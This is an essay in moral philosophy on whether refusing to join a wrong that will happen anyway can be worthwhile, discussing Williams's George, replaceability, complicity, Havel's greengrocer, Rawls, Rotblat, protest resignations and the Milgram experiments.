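# Expressive and Symbolic Reasons for Refusing to Take Part in Wrongdoing

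## Refusing when refusal will not change the outcome

People sometimes refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even though they know it will happen without them. A conscript may refuse to serve in a war that the army will fight anyway, or a clerk may leave a firm that will replace her within a month. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such refusals can be worthwhile. Defenders cannot point to any harm prevented, so they appeal to what the refuser expresses by refusing, the side she takes, or how she distances herself from the wrong.

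### George the chemist

A standard example comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just taken his doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job, and his poor health limits his options further. His wife works to support the family, and the strain of this is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says that he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that he is not too keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. The post would go instead to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.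 George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Williams thought it implies that George should take the job, and that this is obviously the right answer. George's family would get a salary, and the weapons research would go more slowly. Someone who hates these weapons and considers only what will become of them should want George to do the research.

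In Williams's version, refusing makes things worse, and an argument about the case can easily turn into an argument about its facts, such as whether the other man is really so zealous or whether George might find another job. A small change avoids both problems. Suppose there are two vacancies with the same pay, one at the warfare laboratory and one at a paint factory, and two equally able chemists whose families are equally hard up. The other man takes whichever post George doesn't. Either man would run the same experiments in the laboratory at the same pace and get the same findings. Nobody will ever learn why George chose as he did, and neither man will be troubled by his job. The same weapons and paint are produced, and both families are provided for, whatever George does. His choice affects only which man does the weapons research.

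Whether that counts as a difference in results depends on how one understands *consequentialism*, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Consequentialists hold that only the results of an act bear on whether it is right. In Williams's more exact formulation, the right act is whichever available act brings about the best state of affairs. But "state of affairs" is broad enough that someone could call George's having worked on nerve gas a bad state of affairs in itself, apart from anything the gas does. J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in the first half of the book, rejects this move. He argues that if "having just kept a promise" could count as a good result in its own right, anyone who believed in keeping promises for their own sake would be a utilitarian, and the word would mean nothing. Williams is a little more permissive, since he lets a consequentialist value some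 actions in themselves, as when a person simply enjoys doing something.

On Smart's narrower reading, the consequentialist has no preference between the two ways of sharing out the jobs. He does not tell George to take the laboratory post or blame him for choosing the paint factory, but he sees nothing in favor of that choice. It does not help George to point out that, if he refuses, the research will go ahead only through another man's free decision. As Williams explains, a consequentialist treats all causal connections alike, so what George lets happen through someone else counts as much as what he does himself.

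### Replaceability

The altered case depends on *replaceability*, the fact that someone else would do the work if the refuser did not. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) gives the example of Sophie, a doctor who works for a charity and saves ten lives a week. Had she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient doctor would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

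The same subtraction works for harm. MacAskill argues that if Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she leaves other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide is emitted with her in the job than with her replacement. If *h* is the harm the laboratory's research does with George there and *r* is the harm it does with the other man, George adds *h* − *r* by taking the job. In Williams's story *r* is larger, so the difference is negative and George does some good by accepting. In the altered story the difference is zero.

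MacAskill does not think this calculation justifies every kind of work. He calls some careers reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, and holds that there are strong reasons against them that do not depend on results, as well as some that do. He puts a job with an arms company in a milder class, the "morally controversial".

Exact replacement is an idealisation. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours corrected readers who had been using the replaceability argument to dismiss the direct harm of a job. It pointed out that replaceability shows only that a person's effect is smaller than it looks, not that it is zero. A laboratory whose first choice turns down the job may wait months for a replacement or hire someone worse.

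George's decision may also have what Williams calls remoter effects: it may change his character, influence people who hear of it, or bar him from useful work later. Williams is wary of appeals to these effects because, he remarks, people demand very little evidence for such guesses when they support the respectable answer. In actual cases some of the guesses will be true, and a refuser may be entitled to rely on them. The altered case excludes them, so if George still has a reason to choose the paint factory, that reason does not come from anything his choice brings about.

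*Refusal* here means declining or ceasing to take part in an activity because one judges it wrong. A technician who walks out on grounds of conscience after ten years at the laboratory has refused in this sense, but a chemist who turns down a job there because the commute is too long has not. The refuser's judgement can be mistaken, and it need not be stated. George can refuse in a two-line letter that gives no reasons. The discussion below assumes that George is right about the research, since otherwise there would be no wrongdoing for him to keep out of.

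### Sharing in a wrong without making a difference to it

Suppose George takes the laboratory job after all. Years later, someone injured by the weapons asks him to account for himself, and he answers that it would all have happened without him. His answer is true, but whether it clears him of responsibility depends on what *complicity* requires. Being complicit means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, and on one influential view a person can do that without having made any difference.

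Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, defends this view in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a chapter of his book *Complicity*. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz discusses a raid by a thousand aircraft carrying eight thousand men, in which exactly as many people would have died had 999 aircraft flown. Each crewman can therefore truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over what happened. Most people assume that a person is accountable for a harm only if he made some difference to it and could have controlled whether it came about. On these assumptions, nobody in the aircraft is accountable for the firestorm.

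Kutz gives up the assumptions and replaces them with the principle that whoever intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). He links the individual to the outcome through a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something that a group does. In his example, one person buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, and neither purchase makes sense except as a contribution to their shared picnic.

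He does not think that all participants are accountable in the same way. A man who kills with his own hands has a different relation to his victim than a man who was one of eight thousand participants. Levine's own view is that no one should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but that they owe something a person at home in Iowa at the time does not: regret, remembrance, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

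Each bomber at Dresden was superfluous because so many others were flying at the same moment. George would not be superfluous in the laboratory, because he would do the experiments himself, though another man was waiting to do them. Kutz's principle covers both cases because it does not depend on how much difference the individual made.

Two of Kutz's examples are closer to George's case. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory where the US Defense Department funds a technology that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that her disclaimer suggests she has already half accepted her part in it. Pauer-Studer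 thinks this argument depends too much on psychology, since some people can keep up such a disclaimer for years without feeling any strain. She would base the charge of complicity on the role itself, because a person cannot coherently call her job harmless when it consists in serving an institution with harmful aims. On either view, private reservations would not exempt George from the charge once he joined the staff.

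Other philosophers think Kutz separated complicity from causation too quickly. The legal philosopher John Gardner begins *Complicity and Causality* (2007) with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world but need not let it come through him. Gardner concludes that a wrong cannot come through someone who contributed nothing to it. In his view, accomplices influence the world just as the main wrongdoers do, but through what those wrongdoers go on to do. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* about consumers who buy from companies that do wrong, also requires a causal contribution, but holds that a purchase can contribute to a harm even when so many other people are buying that the harm would have been the same without it.

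The disagreement matters a good deal for shoppers and bomber crews but less for George, whose experiments would clearly contribute causally to the weapons. A defender of the causal requirement could still ask whether a contribution counts for less when someone else was ready to make it.

### What a refusal might do

These points concern what George would be answerable for if he accepted the job. They leave open what he achieves by refusing, which is harder to answer when his family needs the money. In a version of the case without the paint factory, his wife is again worn out, he has children to support, and his replacement would still do exactly the same work. If George refuses, he gives up a salary his family badly needs, and the laboratory carries on exactly as it would have if he had accepted.

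In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979, reprinted 1991), the American philosopher Thomas Hill asks why anyone would protest against an injustice with no reasonable hope of doing good. His question applies equally to refusal. People usually protest to stop an injustice, to prevent another, or at least to touch some consciences. But sometimes the wrongdoers will not listen, the protester runs a risk, and the long-run effects on others are slight or include as much harm as help. Hill reports that attitudes to such protest diverge sharply. Some people say that one cannot stand silently by, and admire those who speak out at a risk to themselves whether or not any good comes of it. Others find the gesture foolish. Hill thinks the second attitude is easy to understand because it rests on consequentialist reasoning. He explains the first by arguing that a person can have reason to dissociate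 herself from a wrong that she cannot stop.

Critics also make a harsher objection, which may be called the self-protection charge: refusal serves only the refuser's own sense of innocence. George avoids taking part, but his children suffer for it, and the people whom the weapons threaten are no safer. In Hill's version of the charge, the protester merely wants, self-righteously, to be or to appear morally "pure".

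Those who defend refusals like George's often conflate three claims. The first is that by refusing he tells other people something, for instance that decent chemists do not do this work. The second is that his refusal affirms a value, such as the worth of the lives the weapons would take. The third is that refusing changes his relation to the wrong, because he stops being, or never becomes, one of the people doing it.

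The third of these can hold in complete secrecy. *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* contrasts the person who breaks a law publicly in protest with the conscientious refuser, such as a young man who quietly evades the draft so as not to be complicit in an evil undertaking. He can avoid complicity without anyone finding out. Such a refuser may not be affirming much, either. Suppose George judges weapons work wrong only because his church forbids it, as it forbids meat on Fridays, and he does not care about the possible victims. He declines without a word to anyone. It would be a stretch to say that he has affirmed the worth of those people's lives, yet he has stayed out of the work as fully as a chemist who refuses out of compassion.

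Now suppose that the laboratory filled the post on Monday and that George, not knowing this, writes on Tuesday to turn it down. This George does care about the victims. He has given up, so far as he knows, a salary that his family needs, and he has done it for their sake. But the letter goes into a bin unread, so he has told nobody anything. He was never going to work there, so he stands towards the research just where he would have stood if he had written to accept. If his act does anything, it affirms a value. (Some would deny that one can affirm anything without an audience. They would have to say that George's letter accomplished nothing at all.)

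Suppose instead that the churchgoing George writes the letter on the Tuesday and sends a copy to the local newspaper, which prints it. Readers learn that a young chemist has turned down weapons work because he thinks it wrong, and some of them may reflect on it. But he has still not affirmed the worth of lives he does not care about, and he has not kept out of weapons work by refusing, since there was still no job for him to take.

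One of these claims can be true of George when another is false, because they depend on different things. His refusal tells people something only if they hear of it and understand it. Whether he affirms a value seems to depend on why he acts, and whether he is clear of the wrong depends on what he has and has not taken part in. A technician who resigns from the laboratory after ten years stops adding to her share in its work, but she still took part for those ten years, however well the newspapers report her resignation. Even if all three claims are true of George, his wife can still ask whether any of them is a good enough reason to give up the salary.

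## How a refusal comes to say something, and what others hear

George's refusal communicates something only if other people understand it, and it is harder to make yourself understood by not doing something than by speaking. Most chemists do not work at the laboratory, for example, and nobody infers from this that they object to nerve gas.

An omission can convey a message when four conditions hold. The omitted act must already mean something to the people watching. They must know that the refuser had the chance to do it, usually because someone asked him. They must have reason to set aside more ordinary explanations, such as illness or a better offer. Finally, they must recognize what he means by not doing it. Philosophers of language call this recognition *uptake*.

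### The greengrocer's window

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright Václav Havel (1978) imagines the manager of a fruit-and-vegetable shop under communist rule who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. The manager has no particular feelings about the unity of workers. Headquarters sent him the poster with the vegetables, and he put it up because he has done so for years, because everyone does, and because leaving it out could mean trouble.

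In Havel's account, the greengrocer still uses the poster to tell his superior that he knows what he must do, behaves as expected, and therefore has a right to be left in peace. The message also protects him from informers. Hardly anyone reads the words. Havel writes that a woman who stopped at the window could say whether the shop had tomatoes, but probably not what was on the poster, though she may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour before. She does notice the general look of a town covered in slogans, which reminds her what everyone else is doing and what she had better do.

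Unlike the meaning of a shudder, the meaning here depends on a local convention, so a foreign visitor might take the shopkeepers for committed Marxists. The act also has this meaning whatever the person privately thinks. Robert Bork's case is similar. In October 1973, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon wanted to get rid of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than fire Cox, and his deputy also refused, but Bork, the US solicitor general, dismissed Cox. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, points out that Bork also opposed the firing and had thought of resigning, but believed that the Justice Department would be crippled if he followed the other two. Many people regard him as the villain anyway.

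The greengrocer in Havel's story one day stops putting up the slogans. He stops voting in elections he knows to be a farce, says what he thinks at political meetings, and openly supports the people his conscience tells him to support. His superiors move him to the warehouse on lower pay. He loses hope of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into higher education. Havel thinks that by refusing, the greengrocer has "addressed the world". Everyone had been behaving as if the slogans were sincere, and once one man stops, the others can see that they have been pretending. Havel holds that the pretence works only if everyone keeps it up, so one person who stops threatens it, however little power he has.

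This greengrocer does more than leave out a poster, though. He also speaks his mind at meetings, and nobody needs a theory to explain how that gets his point across. Suppose he had only left the poster in its box. The official who sent it would notice, but the woman buying tomatoes probably would not, since by Havel's own account she never saw the slogan when it was there. She might find out weeks later, when she sees a new manager and asks what happened to the old one. In that case, she would learn of his refusal mostly because his superiors had punished him.

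Havel explains why those who notice would understand. He believes that people who conform still wish to live truthfully, and that an open refusal finds its audience in this "hidden sphere". Because they share both the convention and the doubt, they need no explanation. The greengrocer tells them little new about the regime, but they learn that an ordinary shop manager was prepared to stop conforming. Havel, who was himself a dissident, offers an imagined case and a hope rather than a report of what shoppers did, so his account doesn't show how many people would really take a refusal this way.

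George's refusal would mean less to other people than the greengrocer's. If he took the laboratory job, most people would conclude that he needed a salary, not that he was declaring loyalty to chemical warfare. Because accepting the job would mean so little to them, declining it means little too. It would mean more in a town where everyone knew what the laboratory did and some chemists already made a point of staying away.

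### Silence in answer to a question

The second condition, that people know someone asked, is easiest to see when the omission is literally silence. Tanesini (2017), in *Eloquent Silences*, observes that all silences are alike in themselves. A sleeper is silent, and so is a political dissident whose interrogators want the names of other activists. The interrogators can tell what the dissident means because they know what they asked for, and that she heard and could have answered. Tanesini explains this with the idea of an *adjacency pair*, two moves in a conversation where the second responds to the first, as an answer responds to a question. The dissident's silence is the second move, and it gets its content from the demand.

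Tanesini writes only about silence, but the explanation seems to apply to other omissions too. The older chemist made George the offer, so he can understand George's refusal. George's future colleagues at the paint factory never heard of the offer, so they won't know from seeing him work there that he refused anything.

Philip Pettit and Sanford Goldberg argue that a speaker may presume, unless there is some special reason to think otherwise, that listeners who stay silent accept what he has said. If they are right, a person who wants to dissent had better speak up. Tanesini replies that they confuse two kinds of behavior. Someone who lets a remark pass and carries on chatting does suggest that all is well, but someone who falls pointedly silent when it is her turn to talk suggests that something is wrong. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher Paul Grice, a guest at a tea party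 calls an acquaintance an old bag, there is an appalled silence, and then somebody mentions the weather. Nobody present would think that the company had agreed. Silence does mean assent at a wedding when the minister asks whether anyone knows of an impediment, but only because he has told the congregation to speak now or accept the marriage.

She adds that silence can work better than argument. Answering a slur with reasons treats it as a contribution to the discussion, whereas refusing to answer conveys that it was not one. Silence can also help people whom others tend not to believe, because an audience has to trust a speaker about what it is told but can see for itself what it is shown. Herod showed Salome that John the Baptist was dead by giving her his head, so she did not have to take Herod's word for it. Tanesini argues that the silent protester likewise displays her dissent instead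 of asserting it, so a hostile audience cannot so easily dismiss it as insincere.

This last argument is limited, because the interrogators can see that the dissident is not answering, but not why. She might be loyal to her friends or afraid of them, or she might not know any names. Tanesini's own examples illustrate the difficulty. A class that says nothing when the teacher invites comments may be challenging his authority, or it may be bored. A white audience that sits in silence after a black man describes the discrimination he has suffered may be conveying, she suggests, that nobody should expect them to know about such things. A refusal shows that someone has refused, but the audience can learn the reason only if they can already guess it, or if the refuser tells them and they believe him.

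### Addressing the public and declining an order

Not everyone who refuses is trying to send a message. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguishes people who break the law to address their fellow citizens from people who simply will not do what the law commands. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious but political act contrary to law, usually done to change a law or policy. People who engage in it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and declare that the majority is violating principles it claims to hold. Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech, done openly and with fair notice, because a secret appeal to the public would make no sense.

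*Conscientious refusal*, in Rawls's terms, is noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order. His examples include the early Christians who would not perform the rites of the pagan state, the Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag, and Thoreau, who would not pay a tax that made him an agent of injustice to others. The authorities generally know whether a person has complied, since they gave the order. But the refuser is not appealing to the convictions of the community, which he may not share. He hopes no occasion to disobey will arise, and he may not expect to change anything. Rawls prefers the term conscientious *evasion* when the person can hide his noncompliance, as people did when they secretly broke the fugitive slave laws.

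Rawls designed the distinction between civil disobedience and conscientious refusal for democracies that are already nearly just, which excludes Havel's Czechoslovakia, and for legal commands, which excludes George, whom nobody has ordered to do anything. He also says there is no sharp line in practice and the same action can have strong elements of both. The distinction is still useful here because the two kinds of lawbreaker can fail in different ways. Civil disobedience fails in its purpose if the public never hears of it, but a soldier who declines to shoot prisoners has still not shot them, even if the public never finds out.

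Someone may reach the public without setting out to address it. Rawls thinks that pacifists are wrong to reject all wars, including just wars of self-defense. But he also thinks that their protests may make a society more just on balance, because they alert citizens to the wrongs that governments tend to commit in their name. So an audience can benefit from a refusal while rejecting the refuser's reasons.

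### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying in their thousands every day on the Eastern Front. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

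The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It contained dates and details that Rotblat could easily refute, and the chief conceded that it was worthless, but he still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In 1985 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article *Leaving the Bomb Project*. According to its heading, he was explaining his decision for the first time.

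Rotblat's departure in 1944 met almost none of the conditions for carrying a message. The public did not know the project existed, so neither working on it nor leaving it had any public meaning. His colleagues knew what he was leaving, but he had agreed to give them a false explanation that was easy to believe. Only a few people, including his superior James Chadwick and the intelligence chief, knew the truth. According to Rotblat, some scientists at Los Alamos agreed that the work should have stopped when the German danger ended, but were unwilling to take a stand alone because they feared for their careers. They were the people most likely to be affected by his example, but they did not hear his reasons until long after the war.

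Perhaps his refusal reached its audience forty years late, when readers in 1985 learned his reasons from an article. He could have written an article condemning the bomb even if he had stayed until the end, as others did, but his departure added evidence that he had acted on his view when doing so was inconvenient.

An audience can also recognise that someone refused on principle but mistake the principle. Admirers tend to remember Rotblat as a man who would not build the bomb, but his objection was to this project once its purpose had gone. He writes that his fear of a German bomb had proved groundless and that his participation had become "pointless". He also admits that, not being an absolute pacifist, he cannot guarantee that he would not behave in the same way again.

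### Why a costly refusal is easier to believe

Without a cover story, onlookers have to work out the motive, and they usually consider what the refuser gave up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten in every hundred chemists object strongly to weapons research. All hundred receive a job offer from the laboratory and another, at the same pay, from the paint factory. Nine of the ten objectors turn the laboratory down, and so do 45 of the other ninety, because they prefer paint or live nearer the factory. Nine of the 54 who refuse are therefore objectors, so an observer who sees a chemist refuse should put the chance that he objects at one in six.

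Now suppose there is no paint factory, so refusing means having no job. Most objectors give in, and only four of the ten refuse. Hardly any of the other ninety will give up a salary without a strong reason, so say one of them refuses. The chance that a refuser is an objector has risen from one in six to four in five, although the refusers have done the same thing as before. It has risen because the prospect of losing a salary deters a larger share of the people without conviction than of the objectors.

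People learn almost nothing from George's refusal if he can have the paint factory job at the same pay. They have good reason to believe him if his family needs the money and he has no other offer, but that hardship is what his wife objects to, and she and the children bear a large part of it. A sceptic might say that George has shown how much he will let other people give up for his principles.

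Rawls thinks the civilly disobedient accept their punishment because the sacrifice helps to show that they are sincere. Being completely open and nonviolent, he writes, is a way to "give bond of one's sincerity", since it is not easy to convince others that one's acts are conscientious, or even to be sure of it oneself. *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy*, by the philosopher Marshall Cohen, agrees that accepting the penalty helps to establish how serious a protester is, but notes that it does not always show that he is disinterested. A young man who goes to prison for protesting against the draft has something to gain if the draft ends. Cohen therefore wants people who are too old for the army to join the protest. They may sacrifice less than the young man does, but the majority cannot dismiss them as draft-dodgers, because they have nothing to gain.

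If a refuser foresaw what he would lose, then, his refusal shows that something mattered enough to him to be worth the loss. That may have been the wrong itself, a quarrel with his employer, or the prospect of fame. But if a man resigns expecting applause and then cannot find work for five years, those years don't show how much anything mattered to him, because he didn't expect them.

### Resignations with and without protest

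Political scientist Edward Weisband and lawyer Thomas Franck tried to measure the price in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), a survey of officials who resigned from the US government in the twentieth century, with British ministers for comparison. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official's public criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", and if it came between six months before he left and two years after. These are the main figures as Shapiro reports them in his review of the book:

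| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Public protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, 35.8 per cent of the officials who resigned quietly returned to government in some capacity, compared with 11.8 per cent of those who resigned in protest. Weisband and Franck attribute the difference to an American ethic of team play. British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they leave the cabinet, so they have an independent base and a place to explain themselves. Four decades later, JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) still warned that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again had better not resign in protest.

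Taken at face value, the figures suggest that an American official who goes public gives up a great deal, while a British minister who does so gives up nothing on average. If a greater sacrifice is better evidence of conviction, the American's protest should be the better evidence. But the British minister's audience is used to treating a resignation as a protest.

Shapiro doubts that the figures can be taken at face value. They don't show whether a quiet resigner left for high moral reasons or was tired of Washington. Nor do they show whether a protester stayed out of government because his colleagues would not have him back, because the administration had changed, or because he was too disillusioned to want another post. Shapiro also questions the protesters' motives. Weisband and Franck praise Harold Ickes, who left Truman's cabinet in protest, and argue that he cannot have acted from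 self-interest because he was too old to run for president. Truman said that Ickes habitually resigned whenever he didn't get his way, and that he wanted to be president "in the worst way" despite his age. Shapiro admits that Truman's view may also have been self-serving. He suspects that people who resign in protest often need public approval to support opinions they are unsure of, and observes that many of them hoped to be president.

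Shapiro also shows that someone who resigns quietly can get his message across. Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over economic policy and made clear to the president how sharply he disagreed. He did not tell the newspapers, because he thought he had no right to cripple an elected president's policies with a sensational debate. Acheson was silent by Weisband and Franck's standard, but Roosevelt, his intended audience, understood him.

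This is a problem for their larger claim, that every protest resignation benefits the political system by raising the level of public debate, whether or not the policy changes. They may be right, but the benefit depends on the public hearing about the resignation. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) contrasts the officials who left quietly over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and were barely noticed, with the diplomat George Kenney. His public resignation shocked Washington, and three colleagues soon followed him. An engineer leaving an AI company can likewise write an open letter or leave quietly.

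More recent counts are larger. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, finds that more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. In the months after the second began, according to CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, 72 officials resigned publicly after being asked to do something they believed illegal or contrary to their oath. CREW, a watchdog group in Washington, compiled its list from resignation letters, news reports and other public information, so it can include only officials whose reasons became public. It would omit an official who left on the same grounds but told colleagues he wanted more time with his children.

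### What people do when they see someone refuse

Historians can seldom tell how a refusal affected the people who saw it, but psychologists have staged refusals in the laboratory. The best known of these experiments is Stanley Milgram's. His *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) starts from a basic procedure in which an experimenter tells a volunteer to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 each time, up to 450. The other man is an accomplice who gets no shocks, but the volunteer does not know this and hears him complain and demand to be let out. Of forty volunteers, 26 went to 450 volts and 14 broke off.

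Milgram then ran the procedure with forty new volunteers, each sitting with two more accomplices posing as fellow teachers. After the 150-volt shock, when the victim first protested vehemently, one accomplice said he would not continue and took a seat elsewhere in the room. After 210 volts the other also left his chair, saying he was not willing to shock a man against his will. The experimenter told the volunteer to carry on alone. This time 36 of the forty stopped before the end. Of the roughly twenty variations Milgram completed, this one undermined the experimenter's authority most effectively.

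In a third version, the two accomplices obeyed every order, and 29 of the 40 volunteers went to the end, about as many as without accomplices. The volunteers already expected people there to obey, so they learned nothing new from seeing it.

Some volunteers said they had not thought of stopping until the other two stopped. One did not want to look cruel in front of them. Volunteers could react in either way without thinking much about the refusers' moral reasons. They may also be poor judges of why they stopped, since 27 of the 36 who broke off said they would have done so without the example, but only 14 of 40 did so when there was no example. One volunteer who obeyed thought the refusers had reacted normally, and he almost joined them, but he felt that after two people had dropped out he owed it to the experimenter to finish.

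The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of this work in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To spare his participants, he ended every session when they had to decide whether to go on after 150 volts. In the basic condition, 70 per cent of forty participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. In another condition, a supposed fellow participant began as the teacher, became uneasy, and refused to continue at 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over. Burger reasons, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2017), that people in a strange situation look for information about how to behave, and that without a refuser they have only the experimenter to go by. He therefore had reason to expect the refuser to make a difference, but 63 per cent of thirty participants were ready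 to go on, not significantly fewer than in the basic condition.

Burger's refuser was alone and stopped before the victim had protested strongly, so participants could easily have thought him squeamish. Milgram's volunteers saw two people stop, one of them in direct response to the victim's protest. Milgram's figures suggest that the second refuser mattered a great deal. While only one accomplice had refused, 12 volunteers broke off, compared with 7 over the same range of shocks among those who had no company. As soon as the second refused, another 12 broke off, compared with none. The numbers are small, and Milgram did not test a lone refuser separately in this article. Still, the results fit the idea that an audience has to rule out other explanations for a refusal, since a weak stomach is a less plausible explanation for two people stopping than for one.

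The volunteers in these experiments saw someone refuse while they could still change course. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez studied people who had already complied. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), they had participants make a speech against their own convictions, then introduced them to someone who had refused on principle to make it. The participants disliked the refuser, while observers who had not taken part preferred him to someone who had complied. Similarly, people who had gone along with a task that had a racist slant disliked a person who had refused, but observers did not. In a further study, the researchers traced this dislike to the participants' belief that the refuser would look down on them. It disappeared when participants had first written about a quality or value important to them, presumably because they then felt less need to defend themselves.

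Havel had expected something like this. He writes that people living under the system come to see anyone who stays out as arrogant and as attacking them personally. They understand that the refuser thinks the act wrong, and since they did it themselves, they take his refusal as a judgement on them. The people who would have worked with George at the laboratory would be best placed to know what he had turned down and why, but they might also be the least inclined to think well of him for it.

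### When nobody understands

George may have meant something by his letter even if it goes into the bin unread. Grice held that a person means something by an act only if he intends it to affect an audience, partly through their recognising that intention. The philosopher Mitchell Green, whom Tanesini also discusses, requires only that a person openly show his commitment to something and intend this to be open. A prisoner can mean it when he declares his innocence to people he knows will not believe him. George could certainly satisfy Green's condition, though meaning something in this sense does not amount to telling anyone.

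So when others don't understand what George's refusal expresses, its defender has only the other two claims left, that refusing affirms the value of lives he cannot protect and that it keeps him out of a wrong he cannot stop. A well-known convention or a large sacrifice can make a refusal easier to understand, but neither supports these claims. The defender has to explain separately why affirming those lives or staying out of the wrong is worth giving up a salary.

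A refusal that others understand also raises a difficulty. If people understand George's refusal and some of them turn down similar work because of it, that is one of what Williams calls the "remoter effects" of an act, and a consequentialist can weigh it against the salary he gave up like any other result.

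## Thomas Hill on dissociating oneself from injustice

Even if nobody understands George's refusal, it may change how he is related to the wrong. Philosophers who think such a change can be worth making for its own sake often start from Hill's essay on symbolic protest. But Hill writes about protesters, who usually already have some tie to the wrongdoers as fellow citizens, colleagues or neighbors. George has never set foot in the laboratory, so it isn't obvious that Hill's argument covers him.

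### Why a futile protest might have a point

One can set out the argument in seven steps.

1. Sometimes a person protests against a serious injustice at some risk to herself, with no reasonable hope of doing any good.
2. If only probable consequences count, nothing speaks for her protest, and the risk speaks against it.
3. Many people admire her all the same, and they don't wait to find out whether she did any good on balance.
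4. So either their admiration is a mistake, or they are responding to something other than results.
5. By protesting, she separates herself from the wrong. Had she kept quiet, she would have been going along with it.
6. A person can reasonably want to separate herself from a wrong for its own sake, whether or not anything further comes of it.
7. So a protest that changes nothing can still have a point, and the people who admire it need not be mistaken.

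Hill's argument depends mainly on the idea of separating oneself from injustice. Bennett (2023), in *Desert and Dissociation*, groups Hill with Jean Harvey and Joseph Raz, who also defend protest that plainly cannot improve matters. On Bennett's reading, all three think that by protesting, a person escapes the compromised position of having merely acquiesced.

Hill describes the opposing view as holding, in part, that nobody has to take a risk unless good will probably come of it. Someone could accept this and still admire the protester, because people often admire acts they don't think were required. The seven steps show at most that a futile protest can be worth making. But a person who says "One cannot stand silently by" seems to mean something stronger, that silence would be wrong.

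A consequentialist can reply to the point about admiration that people who denounce injustice when doing so is useless probably also denounce it when doing so is useful, so a community does well to honor them in both cases. This explains why others should praise the protester, but it gives her no reason to protest. On this account, she is acting on a valuable habit in a case where it does no good. Her admirers think that she has seen her situation correctly, but the consequentialist can answer that they are wrong, and nothing in the first four steps shows otherwise.

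The defender therefore needs some independent reason to believe that people can sensibly care about separation for its own sake. Suppose a man learns that the friends he dines with every month once beat up a tramp, and that they still laugh about it. He can't undo the beating, and they will neither repent nor do it again. Most people would think he had a reason to stop dining with them, and would find it odd to ask what he hoped to achieve. That reason would hardly be weaker if he still enjoyed the dinners as much as ever.

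### What it takes to dissociate oneself

Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, draws together what Hill and later writers require for dissociation. Hill stresses that inward disapproval is not enough. A technician who detests the laboratory's work but tells nobody and turns up every morning has not dissociated herself from it. An empty gesture is not enough either. A manager who signs an open letter against the work only because his whole department is signing has performed the outward act without the required attitude.

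Zheng reads Hill as setting a further condition, that symbolic protest counts as dissociation only when the person has no opportunity for genuine opposition. Suppose a clerk could send her employer's records to a magistrate who would stop the wrong. If she resigns in protest without sending them, she has not dissociated herself by this standard, however sincere she is. Hill also treats the likelihood that dissociation will do some good as one factor in how much praise it deserves. So he does care about results, but his argument is meant for people who have no way left to achieve them.

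It is harder to say when someone has no way left to oppose an injustice. Risk alone can't make opposition unavailable, since Hill's protester is already taking risks. A one in a thousand chance of successful opposition also doesn't seem enough to rule out a symbolic protest, or there would hardly ever be one. Presumably opposition is available only when the chance of success is large enough, and the sacrifice small enough, that a person who cared about the victims would attempt it.

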